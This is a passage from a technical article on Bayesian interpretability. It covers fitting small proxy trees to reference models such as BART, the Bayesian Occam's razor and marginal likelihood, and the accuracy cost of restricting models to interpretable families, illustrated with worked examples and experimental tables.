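A penalised fit to the data uses the same formula but replaces the reference means with the observed outcomes. Suppose these outcomes are 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 and 6. The best two-leaf tree then splits after the second input, with leaf values of 1.5 and 4.5. If the reference means are correct, the high third outcome is noise that moved the split to the wrong place, and this tree's squared mismatch with the means is 5.5, compared with 4 for the proxy. But if the outcome really does jump at the third input and the reference model has smoothed the jump away, the proxy will miss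 it too.

### Why forecasts can be better targets than data

Piironen and colleagues prove when this substitution helps a linear model. They compare two ways of estimating its coefficients, from the observed outcomes and from a reference model's forecasts. If the reference model's errors have the same variance v and are uncorrelated, the expected reduction in squared error from using the forecasts is

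(p/n) × (σ² − v − B)

Here p is the number of inputs, n the number of records, σ² the variance of the noise in the outcomes, and B a term for the reference model's bias. The forecasts are better targets than the noisy data if they are closer to the true average outcome.

With 10 inputs, 50 records, a noise variance of 4, a reference variance of 1 and no bias, the gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With 5,000 records and the same variances, it is 0.006. If the reference model's variance and bias add up to more than 4, using its forecasts makes the small model worse. The theorem covers only linear models, with predictions at the inputs already in the data, but by the same reasoning, trees probably gain most when data are scarce and noisy.

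Piironen and colleagues also tested the method on five medical data sets, each with 54 to 102 cases and 1,536 to 22,283 possible inputs. One version of the projection kept 3.7 inputs on average, while the lasso kept 10.8 or 20.3, depending on how they set its penalty. Most of the methods they compared had similar accuracy.

### Carrying uncertainty into the proxy

A reference model's posterior contains many plausible versions of its forecasts. To carry this uncertainty over to the proxy, the modeller can fit a separate proxy to each of several posterior draws. In the two-leaf tree above, suppose three draws have average forecasts of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 over the first three inputs. The first leaf then takes one of these values for each draw, and thousands of draws would give a credible interval for it.

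Woody and colleagues point out that projection uses the observed outcomes only once, to fit the reference model. An analyst who picks a few inputs and then refits a model to the same data uses them twice. In the crime data, refitting gave narrower intervals than projection did because it ignored the uncertainty about which inputs matter.

Trees create an extra difficulty because each draw may lead to different splits, and nobody can read thousands of trees as one model. Piironen and colleagues sort the draws into clusters and fit one small model to each. In an example with 50 cases and 30 inputs, ten clusters gave practically the same forecasts as projecting every draw. Ten trees would still be a small ensemble, so Afrabandpey and colleagues fit a single tree to the averaged forecasts in their experiments. Their formula allows for uncertainty about the tree, but the trees they tested do not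 show it.

The modeller can also measure how much a proxy leaves out. Woody and colleagues calculate the share of the variation in the reference forecasts that the proxy reproduces. In the worked example, this share is 77% for two leaves and 91% for three. In one of their simulations, two inputs interacted. A summary with a separate curve for each input reproduced 61% of the variation, and one that allowed for that interaction reproduced about 96%. A low share suggests that the proxy is too simple to represent the reference model.

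### Experiments with trees of equal size

Afrabandpey and colleagues used seven public data sets: body fat, baseball salaries, insurance risk of cars ("auto risk"), bicycle rentals, fuel consumption ("auto mpg"), wine quality and Boston house prices. They trained on 75% of each data set, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

They first checked how much the quality of the reference model affects the proxy. On three data sets, they fitted trees to a well-tuned BART model, a BART model with only three trees, and a Gaussian process. More accurate reference models led to more accurate proxy trees. On one data set, some trees predicted better than the Gaussian process they were fitted to, possibly because trees give more cautious predictions for cases unlike those in the training data.

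The main experiment compared two trees with the same number of leaves, one fitted to BART's predictions (the interpretability utility approach) and the other fitted directly to the training data (the interpretability prior approach). The tree fitted to BART had the lower average error at every size on every data set, except for three-leaf trees on auto risk. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance for the smallest trees, but were statistically credible on all the data sets for moderately large trees.

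They also compared their method with two non-Bayesian methods that simplify a random forest. BATrees fits a single tree to the forest's predictions, and node harvest keeps a weighted selection of nodes from shallow trees. The table shows the average RMSE, with the average model size in brackets. The last column gives the error of the forest that BATrees approximated.

| Data set | Node harvest | BATrees | Utility, 10 leaves | Utility, 15 leaves | Random forest |
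|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 5.14 (34) | 5.26 (20) | 5.15 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Baseball | 783 (36) | 1,020 (15) | 755 | 769 | 756 |
| Auto risk | 0.78 (37) | 0.79 (20) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Bicycle rentals | 913 (48) | 907 (34) | 934 | 904 | 682 |
| Auto mpg | 3.47 (59) | 3.39 (28) | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.83 |
| Wine quality | 0.67 (51) | 0.66 (43) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The better of the two utility trees had the lowest error among the simple models on three data sets, tied for lowest on wine quality, and came a close second on the other two. Its main advantage is that it was usually much smaller. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because node harvest produces an ensemble and its size is measured in nodes, not the leaves of one tree. The methods also imitated different models, BART and the random forest, so part of any difference may come from those models. On five of the six data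 sets, the random forest was more accurate than all the simple models.

The last accuracy test examined explanations of single forecasts. LIME, a widely used method, generates artificial cases close to the real one and fits a sparse linear model to the opaque model's outputs for them. Afrabandpey and colleagues fitted small trees instead, using 200 artificial cases for each forecast and BART as the opaque model. They measured the squared difference between the explanation's output and BART's. The trees scored 2.94 on Boston housing and 0.010 on auto risk, while LIME with two inputs scored 4.86 and 0.014. With three inputs, however, LIME did better than the trees, scoring 2.48 and 0.006. Limiting LIME to two inputs was reasonable because the trees used an average of 2.03 and 2.4, but the ranking depends on that limit.

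### What the comparison with a prior tested

The name "interpretability prior" is too broad for what the main experiment tested. For that condition, Afrabandpey and colleagues fitted an ordinary CART tree to the data. They reasoned that restricting the model to trees is itself a prior assumption. They did not try a soft prior over trees, such as the one from 1998, or compare their method with Bayesian rule lists.

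The comparison also held the number of leaves equal, so the same preference for simplicity applied to both arms. The only difference was whether the tree had to fit the observed outcomes or BART's forecasts. The result is good evidence that a reference model helps when data are limited, but much weaker evidence about whether a preference for simplicity belongs in the prior or in a utility function. A fairer test would give a Bayesian tree model a prior for small trees and compare its most probable tree with a proxy of the same size. It would also use a stronger search in both arms, because part of the gap may come from the way CART grows trees from noisy data.

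The size of the data sets matters too. McLatchie and colleagues use a version of the body fat data that covers only 251 people. If the theorem for linear models is a good guide, the advantage over a direct fit would shrink with many more records.

Afrabandpey and colleagues also claim their trees are more stable, meaning they change less when the data change. They drew ten random samples from each data set, fitted a tree to each sample, and scored all 45 pairs of trees by comparing their splits. A higher score means the trees differ more.

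| Data set | Fitted to the data | Fitted to BART |
|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Baseball | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Auto risk | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Auto mpg | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Wine quality | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Only the difference on body fat was statistically significant. They acknowledge that this rules out a general conclusion, but their abstract and conclusion still list stability among the method's advantages. With scores this high, a doctor who collected a new sample could expect either method to produce a rather different tree.

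### What has followed

Statisticians have since used the two-step approach widely, mostly in forms similar to the earlier projection methods. McLatchie and colleagues report that projpred, a package for this purpose in the statistical language R, was the language's most downloaded Bayesian tool for choosing inputs as of April 2023. *Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends projection to summaries of a distribution's shape and of how cases are grouped.

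*Bayesian subset selection and variable importance for interpretable prediction and classification* (Kowal, 2021) changes the aim of the second step to finding every set of inputs that predicts almost as well as the best one, since there are often many. An analyst can then report the smallest of these sets and check which inputs appear in all of them and which appear in only some. This reduces the risk of overinterpreting one proxy when another would predict as well.

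Applied researchers still fit trees to BART's output. *Combining BART and Principal Stratification* (2024), a study of family planning and women's employment in sub-Saharan Africa, uses them to find a few inputs that account for BART's predictions. Its trees can grow without limit, so they serve as a way to select inputs rather than as models for people to read. *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles* (2025) fits shallow trees to estimated treatment effects to show which groups of survey respondents reacted most strongly.

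Newer models could replace BART as the reference. TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and *TabPFN* (2025) interprets these predictions as approximate Bayesian inference. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that converts a later version into a simpler neural network or a tree ensemble with similar accuracy. The two steps are the same, but here they are meant to make the model easier to deploy, and a person could not follow the resulting network or ensemble.

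Recent Bayesian work also supports keeping the prior for beliefs about the data. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, found that large models usually predict as well as smaller ones, or better, if the prior keeps their forecasts plausible as the number of inputs grows. They recommend projection when a smaller model is needed to reduce cost or aid explanation, but warn that the result depends on the quality of the reference model. *Proximal Empirical Bayes for Sparse Regression with Posterior Decision Support* (2026) likewise fits the full model first and then decides which inputs to keep. Both papers concern regression models, so neither provides the missing evidence on trees.

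### The objection to surrogate models

Rudin objects to fitting a second model, often called a surrogate, to an opaque one. The surrogate is wrong wherever the two models disagree, and anyone looking for mistakes has to check both. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Woody and colleagues do use the word "summary", and say that the summary will generally predict less well than the full model.

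The objection applies fully if a hospital makes its decisions with BART and shows doctors a small tree. In the worked example, a doctor who used the two-leaf tree to explain the forecast at the third input would see 2, but the reference model forecasts 3.

It is much weaker if the hospital discards BART and makes its decisions with the tree. Only the tree's accuracy on new patients then matters, so the test error in the experiments is more relevant than any measure of agreement with BART. The tree can still inherit mistakes from BART, but doctors can find them by reading the tree, as they could with a tree fitted to the data.

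A modeller who wants only the tree might still prefer to fit it to the data with a better search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses an ensemble to guide the search but judges each candidate tree by its errors on the data plus a penalty for size. The resulting tree is guaranteed to score at least as well on this criterion as any single tree that reproduces the ensemble's predictions exactly. The guarantee applies only to the training data, and it doesn't extend to smaller trees that only approximate the ensemble, as the proxies of Afrabandpey and colleagues do. Which method predicts new cases better at a given size probably depends on the noise in the data and the number of records.

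## Whether Bayesian inference favours simple models by itself

Interpretability priors and utility functions both add a preference for small models to Bayesian inference. Many Bayesians hold that the inference already includes such a preference. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, quotes the view that Bayesians need not worry about Occam's razor, because their method applies it automatically wherever it is valid. Occam's razor is the principle that the simpler of two explanations is better if both fit the facts. If it favoured models that people can follow, a separate preference for them would be unnecessary.

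### How the marginal likelihood penalises flexibility

The argument that Bayesian inference favours simple models by itself rests on the marginal likelihood, or evidence. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, starts from the fact that the probabilities a model gives to all possible data sets must add up to one. A flexible model can produce many data sets, so it gives each only a little probability, while a simple model can produce fewer and gives each more. If the observed data are among those the simple model can produce, it has the higher marginal likelihood, even if the flexible model would fit them better with its best parameters.

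The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. If the models were equally plausible beforehand, it equals the odds between them after seeing the data.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, call a hypothesis simpler if it makes sharper predictions. Their main example is the orbit of Mercury. By the 1920s astronomers had measured an unexplained advance of 41.6 arc-seconds per century in the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun. General relativity predicts 42.9 and has no adjustable quantity. Newton's theory could also account for the advance if one added an unseen planet, a ring of matter or a slightly different law of gravity, but each of these has an adjustable quantity that could have produced almost any figure. They represent this freedom by a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 50 arc-seconds.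 An advance of 20 would have been compatible with the adjustable theory but would have refuted relativity. The actual measurement is compatible with both theories and favours relativity by 28.6 to 1.

They call this razor automatic because it doesn't depend on how plausible each theory was at the start. But they add that it does depend on how the analyst models the flexible theory's predictions. If the standard deviation were 500 instead of 50, the same measurement would favour relativity by about 200 to 1.

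### A fair coin against an unknown bias

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times. In one model, the coin is fair and there are no parameters. The other model has one parameter, the chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible before the tosses. Under the second model, every number of heads from 0 to 20 has the same probability, 1/21.

| Heads in 20 tosses | Probability if fair | Probability with unknown bias | Bayes factor |
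|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.048 | 3.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 12 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 2.5 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 14 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 1.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 10 to 1 for the unknown bias |

With 12 heads, a bias of 0.6 makes the data 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does, but the flexible model still has the lower marginal likelihood. MacKay explains this by writing the marginal likelihood as the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter times an "Occam factor". For one parameter, the factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. Here it is 0.265, because the data have ruled out about three quarters of the range that the model allowed. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.265 gives 0.4, or odds of 2.5 to 1 against the flexible model. With 16 heads, the best-fitting bias improves the fit 47-fold, which easily outweighs an Occam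 factor of 0.22.

The width of the prior matters as much as the number of parameters. If the second model allows only biases between 0.4 and 0.8, it still has one parameter, but 12 heads now favour the fair coin by just 1.06 to 1.

The same effect occurs in decision trees. A single leaf holds all ten patients, seven of whom recovered, while a split divides them into two groups of five, with four recoveries in one and three in the other. With the same flat priors as in the rule lists, the probability of the outcomes is again 1/1,320 for the single leaf, but 1/1,800 for the split. The smaller tree is therefore favoured by 1.4 to 1, even without a penalty on leaves. With 100 patients and 35 recoveries in each group of 50, the ratio is 4.4 to 1. Among readable models, then, the razor does remove splits that the data don't support.

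### What happens in large samples

For many records, the marginal likelihood has a simple approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978. In the notation of Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, it is

−log p(data | model) ≈ n L(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Here n is the number of records, d is the number of parameters, and ŵ is the set of parameter values that fit best. L(ŵ) is the negative of the average log score at those values, so n L(ŵ) measures the misfit over all records. Lower totals are better. The logarithm comes from the Occam factor. Uncertainty about each parameter shrinks like 1/√n, so each parameter multiplies the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 1/√n and adds half of log n to the total.

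BIC leaves out every term that doesn't grow with n, including the prior. For the coin with 16 heads, it gives odds of 10.6 to 1, close to the exact 10.3 to 1. With 12 heads, it gives 3.0 to 1, while the exact odds are 2.5 to 1.

Doubling the number of records adds only 0.35 per parameter to the penalty, while the total misfit of an inadequate model doubles. Getting 120 heads in 200 tosses is the same share as 12 in 20, but the Bayes factor is now 4.9 to 1 in favour of the model with unknown bias. With enough records, the data can therefore override this preference for simpler models, much as they can override a soft prior on size. If the truth needs a tree with 40 leaves, the evidence will then favour 40 leaves.

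BIC also assumes that different parameter values always give different forecasts and that the data can pin down each one. Watanabe calls models that meet these conditions regular, and all others singular. Neural networks are singular, as are many models with hidden variables. For these the approximation becomes

−log p(data | model) ≈ n L(w₀) + λ log n

where w₀ is the parameter setting closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. The number λ, which researchers call the real log canonical threshold or learning coefficient, replaces d/2. In a regular model the two are equal.

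Watanabe gives the example of a small neural network with parameters a, b and c whose KL divergence from the truth is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. This is zero whenever c is zero and either a or b is zero. The settings that reproduce the truth therefore form two crossing lines, and no amount of data can narrow them to a single point. Watanabe calculates that λ is 3/4, whereas counting parameters would give 3/2, so with 1,000 records the penalty is 5.2 instead of 10.4.

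λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, avoids this problem by averaging the total misfit over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. Mathematicians are still working out exact values of λ for particular models, as in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026).

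### The argument for very large models

Some Bayesians reject limiting a model's size at all. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, trace this view to Radford Neal, who in 1996 got good results on small data sets by averaging over the parameters of neural networks with many hidden units. On this view, a prior should express what the modeller believes, and hardly anyone believes that a real process has exactly six parameters, so the modeller should use as many parameters as the computer can handle, however few data there are.

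Rasmussen and Ghahramani show that both positions can look right. They generated 24 noisy points from a function that jumps from −1 to 1, and fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to them. A model of order D has a constant term and sine and cosine waves of frequency 1 to D, so it has 2D + 1 coefficients. They compared orders 0 to 11 under two priors.

When the prior allowed waves of every frequency to be equally large, the evidence peaked at about order 6 and fell on both sides, which matches MacKay's description of Occam's razor. The other prior made high-frequency waves smaller, with a variance proportional to 1/d³ at frequency d. Under this prior, the evidence rose with the order and then stayed flat. Adding waves beyond a certain order hardly changed the forecasts, and the error ranges looked more sensible than those of the order-6 model. That model had confidently predicted a dip where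 there were no data.

They then fixed the order at 200 (401 coefficients) and let the exponent vary. Higher exponents give smoother functions. The evidence peaked at an exponent near 3, so it still penalised unnecessarily complex functions, rather than the number of coefficients.

This reconciles the two camps, but it also means that the razor cannot be relied on to limit a model's size. Under a suitable prior, the evidence does not favour a model with 13 coefficients over one with 401, even though a person who wants to follow the model has to deal with all of them. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) restates the razor and then explains double descent in Bayesian terms. In double descent, test error rises as a model grows, then falls again as the model becomes very large.

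### When the evidence picks the less accurate model

A high marginal likelihood does not guarantee accurate forecasts. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, while a modeller choosing between models wants to know how well each will predict after learning from the data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*.

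The marginal likelihood can be written as a product of one-step forecasts, each based on the data before it. For two heads followed by a tail, the coin model with unknown bias assigns the observed outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. The fair coin model gets 1/8. The first forecasts, made with almost no data, count as much as the last. Fong and Holmes (2020) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set, including sizes that leave almost no data for training.

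Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a wave model of order 9 and compared models of order 3 and order 9, giving every coefficient the same wide prior. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, which makes the smaller model about 65 billion times as probable if the two were equally probable beforehand. Yet the order-9 model fitted the true function much better. On average, it predicted better than the order-3 model after 50 points, but its poor early predictions kept its log marginal likelihood lower until there were 297 points.

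They also tested 25 neural networks for classifying images. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation became negative, even though the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This was partly because the approximation they had to use penalises networks for having many parameters. Tuning the prior separately for each layer made the correlation positive again.

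As a partial remedy, they add up only the later forecasts and call the resulting score the conditional marginal likelihood. In the wave example, this score favours order 9.

In reply, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites PAC-Bayes theorems, which limit how badly a model is likely to do on new cases. These theorems give better guarantees when the marginal likelihood is high. The primer describes the debate as "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues had already considered the theorems. They accept the connection between marginal likelihood and these guarantees, but deny that it justifies choosing models by marginal likelihood.

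Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, distinguishes two reasons why a model may forecast badly. Its prior may conflict with the data, which matters less as data accumulate, or its family may not contain the true distribution, which more data cannot fix. If one model has the first problem and its rival has the second, scores based on small samples can rank them in the wrong order. Kirsch shows that this can also happen with the conditional marginal likelihood.

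The wave example fits this diagnosis. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model the prior that had actually generated the coefficients, with smaller values at high frequencies, its marginal likelihood rose above that of the order-3 model, though its fitted curve barely changed. Its lower marginal likelihood under the wide prior correctly reflected how badly that prior described the data, but was a poor guide to which fitted model to use. Anyone who chooses between a small tree and a larger one by marginal likelihood runs the same risk, so it makes sense to check the choice on held-out data.

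For large models, nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood exactly. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, study a common substitute, a lower bound computed with a simpler distribution in place of the true posterior. They prove for linear regression that the usual simplification, which ignores correlations between parameters, leads to underfitting. A different simplification, which they have not seen anyone use in practice, leads to overfitting. How strongly Bayesian inference favours simple models therefore depends partly on an approximation chosen to save computing time.

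### Why a statistically simple model can be hard to follow

These disputes all concern accuracy. Even if the marginal likelihood always chose the model that forecasts best, it would still measure simplicity by how widely a model spreads its predictions. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) notes that the prior implicitly defines this kind of complexity, which may not suit the task. MacKay said explicitly that this penalty does not reflect how much computing a model needs, which he wrote is a matter for decision theory. The effort of reading a model is a burden of the same kind, which supports Afrabandpey and colleagues' case for including it in a utility function.

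A Gaussian process shows how far apart the two kinds of simplicity can be. A common version has two hyperparameters, if the noise level is known: one for how quickly the function varies and one for how far it ranges. Choosing them by marginal likelihood usually works well, and tends to produce a smooth function. But the forecast for a new patient is

α₁ k(x*, x₁) + α₂ k(x*, x₂) + … + αₙ k(x*, xₙ)

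where k measures how similar the new patient is to each past one, and the weights α depend on all the past patients together. With 1,000 records, every forecast is a sum of 1,000 terms. If age is the only input, a doctor can still read the answer off a curve. With 20 inputs there is no curve to plot, and knowing the two hyperparameters doesn't help.

Small trees can lead to the same problem, because the full Bayesian answer averages over models. Rasmussen and Ghahramani say that modellers "really ought to average together predictions from all models", and that picking one is an approximation. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes selection by Bayes factor as an alternative to averaging that needs less computation. In the coin example, averaging produces a forecast that neither model gives. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, the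 fair-coin model has a posterior probability of 0.72 and gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. The other model gives 0.59, and the average, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.53.

Suppose the posterior contains a thousand different trees with three leaves each. Each tree is easy to read, and the Bayesian Occam's razor may well have kept them small. But their average has up to 2,000 splits, and one patient's forecast depends on a leaf from every tree. The average is as readable as a single tree only when nearly all the posterior probability falls on one tree. Otherwise the modeller has to choose between the better forecast and the readable one, as Letham and colleagues did when they published a single rule list that was slightly less accurate than their average.

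In the 2022 paper that introduced TabPFN, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues build its prior from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. The prior favours causal graphs with few nodes and parameters, a preference they justify by Occam's razor. They also acknowledge that any notion of simplicity depends on choosing a criterion.

Training works as follows:

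1. Draw a causal model at random, with simpler ones more likely.
2. Generate an artificial data set from it, using some variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
3. Hide some of the outcomes and train a neural network to predict them from the rest of the data set.
4. Repeat this for about nine million data sets. Half of them come from randomly drawn neural networks instead of causal models, again with a preference for small ones.

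Given a real data set, the trained network produces its forecasts in a single pass. Hollmann and colleagues describe the forecasts as approximating an "infinitely large ensemble" of possible mechanisms, weighted by their posterior probability. The network returns only the probabilities of the outcomes, so the user never sees a graph, even if a graph with three nodes generated the data.

The same combination can arise without anyone designing a prior for it. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studied transformers, the type of network that TabPFN uses, on sequences in which each symbol depends on one or more of those before it. When both a simple rule and a more complex one could explain a sequence, the networks used the simple one. The paper explains this by the same trade-off between fit and complexity as in BIC. Preferring simple rules does not make the networks themselves easier to interpret.

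Later versions of TabPFN, including *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), still use a synthetic prior, and researchers have only begun to work out how the network works internally. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls TabPFN's processing opaque but found signs of structured steps, such as traces of the intermediate results in a multi-step sum. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined which components of version 2.5 perform particular computations. It also tested whether adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity could steer its forecasts, but patterns derived from one set of cases did not work on others.

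## Whether a restriction must cost accuracy

Bayesian inference does not reliably produce readable models by itself, so a modeller who wants one has to restrict which models can be chosen. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study how such a restriction affects accuracy. They deliberately leave "interpretable" undefined and assume only that someone has judged each model in a large family H to be interpretable or not. The interpretable models form a subset, H_I. Any result they prove about choosing from a subset therefore holds whether "interpretable" means small trees, short rule lists or any other class of models within H.

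The judgement of which models are interpretable may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. A doctor who rejects the fitted decision tree and asks for another breaks this condition. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Consider an algorithm that picks the model with the fewest errors on the training data. Its error rate on new cases has two parts:

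error of the chosen model = error of the best model in the family + (error of the chosen model − error of the best model)

The first part is the approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the algorithm has to find the best model from limited data.

A restriction can never lower the approximation error. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good as the best in H_I.

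Restricting the family of models can lower estimation error, because in a large family there is more chance that some poor model has a low training error by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the family. Suppose the best model has a true error of 0.10 and no gap exceeds 0.03. The best model's training error is then at most 0.13. The algorithm chose a model with a training error no higher than that, so the chosen model's true error is at most 0.16, and the estimation error is at most 0.06.

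Removing models from a family cannot increase the family's largest gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new cases. A standard upper bound on this gap grows with √(d/n), where n is the number of training cases and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can reproduce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For linear classifiers with k inputs, d is k + 1. Using 3 inputs chosen in advance instead of 20 reduces d from 21 to 4, and the bound by a factor of about 2.3.

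This proves only that the upper limit on estimation error falls, and the error itself can still rise. For example, a family might contain one rule that is always right, one that is wrong in 40% of cases and one that is wrong in 45%. With 20 training cases, an algorithm will almost certainly find the perfect rule. If that rule is excluded because it is not interpretable, the algorithm has to choose between the other two and will often choose the worse one.

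*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) derives an error bound for models that must satisfy exact statistical requirements. This bound also has one part for approximation and one for estimation.

### A crossover at 800 cases

Whether a restriction costs accuracy depends on which part changes more. Suppose the best model in the full family has an error of 0.10, and the best in the restricted family has 0.13. With 200 cases, the estimation errors are 0.08 and 0.02. If both fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, the total errors are:

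| Cases | Full family | Restricted family |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.260 | 0.170 |
| 200 | 0.180 | 0.150 |
| 800 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 3,200 | 0.120 | 0.135 |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0.130 |

The restricted family is more accurate below 800 cases and less accurate above that. Researchers using a hospital's 200 patients and researchers using a national database of 200,000 could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which family is more accurate.

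The crossover comes sooner if the full family contains a nearly perfect model. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that estimation error can then fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the best error is 0 in the full family and 0.03 in the restricted one, the gap is still 0.03, but the restricted family loses its advantage at about 356 cases when only the full family learns at the faster rate.

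### A ceiling on the cost of some restrictions

Experts sometimes require a forecast to move in a known direction as an input increases. For example, insurers may require that a worse claims record never lower the premium. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves that such a requirement raises the lowest achievable error by no more than dropping the input would. A model that ignores the claims record meets the requirement, because its premium doesn't change with the record. The best model that meets the requirement is therefore at least as good as the best one that ignores the input. The same argument works for a limit on how quickly the forecast may change with an input.

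Kriuk tested this on forecasts of wildfire severity, requiring predicted severity to rise or fall as expected with each of four weather variables. Kriuk measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) over the severity classes. The unrestricted model scored 0.603, the restricted one 0.585, and one that ignored the weather variables 0.560. The restriction therefore lowered the score by 0.018, which is within the ceiling of 0.043 but also below 0.022, the smallest difference that Kriuk considers meaningful in these experiments.

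The loss of accuracy was small partly because the model was also given each fire's location, which is a good guide to the local weather. In another comparison, the same weather requirements reduced accuracy by 0.047 when the model was given the location and by 0.347 when it was not. A small reported loss may therefore mean only that the model could get the same information from another input.

Kriuk's proof does not extend to a limit on size. A tree that ignores one input can still need a thousand leaves, so its error gives no upper bound on the accuracy lost by allowing only ten.

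### Changing a correct prior

A Bayesian with a correct prior gains nothing from a restriction, however few data there are. A correct prior here is one that matches how often each parameter value really occurs, as if nature had drawn the value from it. Once the data y are known, the correct distribution for the next outcome is the posterior predictive distribution p(y* | y). Anyone who forecasts with a different distribution r loses the KL divergence between the two on average. Averaging again, over all the data sets that might have occurred, gives

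expected cost = E_y [ KL( p(y* | y) ‖ r(y* | y) ) ]

This can't be negative, so no other forecast does better on average. The result goes back to Aitchison (1975). *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) cites it for forecasts that use a single estimate of the parameter, but the same reasoning also applies to forecasts based on a different prior.

Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of one half, which is equivalent to using a prior that allows only fair coins. Another uses the Beta(10, 10) prior, which favours fair coins without ruling out others. The table shows how much each loses per forecast, in nats, compared with the correct flat prior.

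| Tosses seen | Always one half | Beta(10, 10) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| No limit | 0.193 | 0 |

Before the first toss, everyone forecasts 1/2, so the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy. After one head, the correct forecast is 2/3, and the KL divergence between 2/3 and 1/2 is 0.057. The loss of accuracy from the hard restriction keeps growing because the forecaster ignores more and more evidence. The loss from the soft prior rises at first and then disappears.

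The restriction in the crossover example helped when data were scarce because the algorithm there picks the single model that fits best, whereas a Bayesian averages over all of them. After one head, the best-fitting bias is 1, and a forecaster who relies on it gives tails no chance. Under the flat prior, tails still has probability 1/3, so the expected loss of accuracy is infinite. Always forecasting one half gives an expected loss of only 0.057. A restriction can protect people who pick one model from overconfidence, but people who average under a correct prior don't need that protection.

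### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee applies only when the prior is correct, and in practice no one's prior is exactly right. If the coin is fair, the restricted forecaster loses nothing, while the forecaster with the flat prior loses 0.059 after one toss.

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argued that science needs both estimation within a model and criticism to check whether the model is adequate. The expected loss of accuracy above is part of estimation, because it takes the prior for granted. Criticism might show that the restricted model forecasts better.

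A restriction is most likely to improve forecasts when the original prior is too vague. *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, warns that priors justified by large-sample arguments are often too diffuse when data are scarce, and can lead to nonsensical estimates. A prior that favours small models could improve the forecasts by ruling out some of these estimates.

But a modeller who chose the new prior because people can read the resulting models can't expect it, for that reason alone, to be closer to the truth than the old one. The modeller also needs evidence that small models tend to be right in the field in question, as Letham and colleagues suspect they often are.

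### Many models with nearly the same error

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a reason to expect that the approximation error will often rise very little. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova and colleagues argue that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

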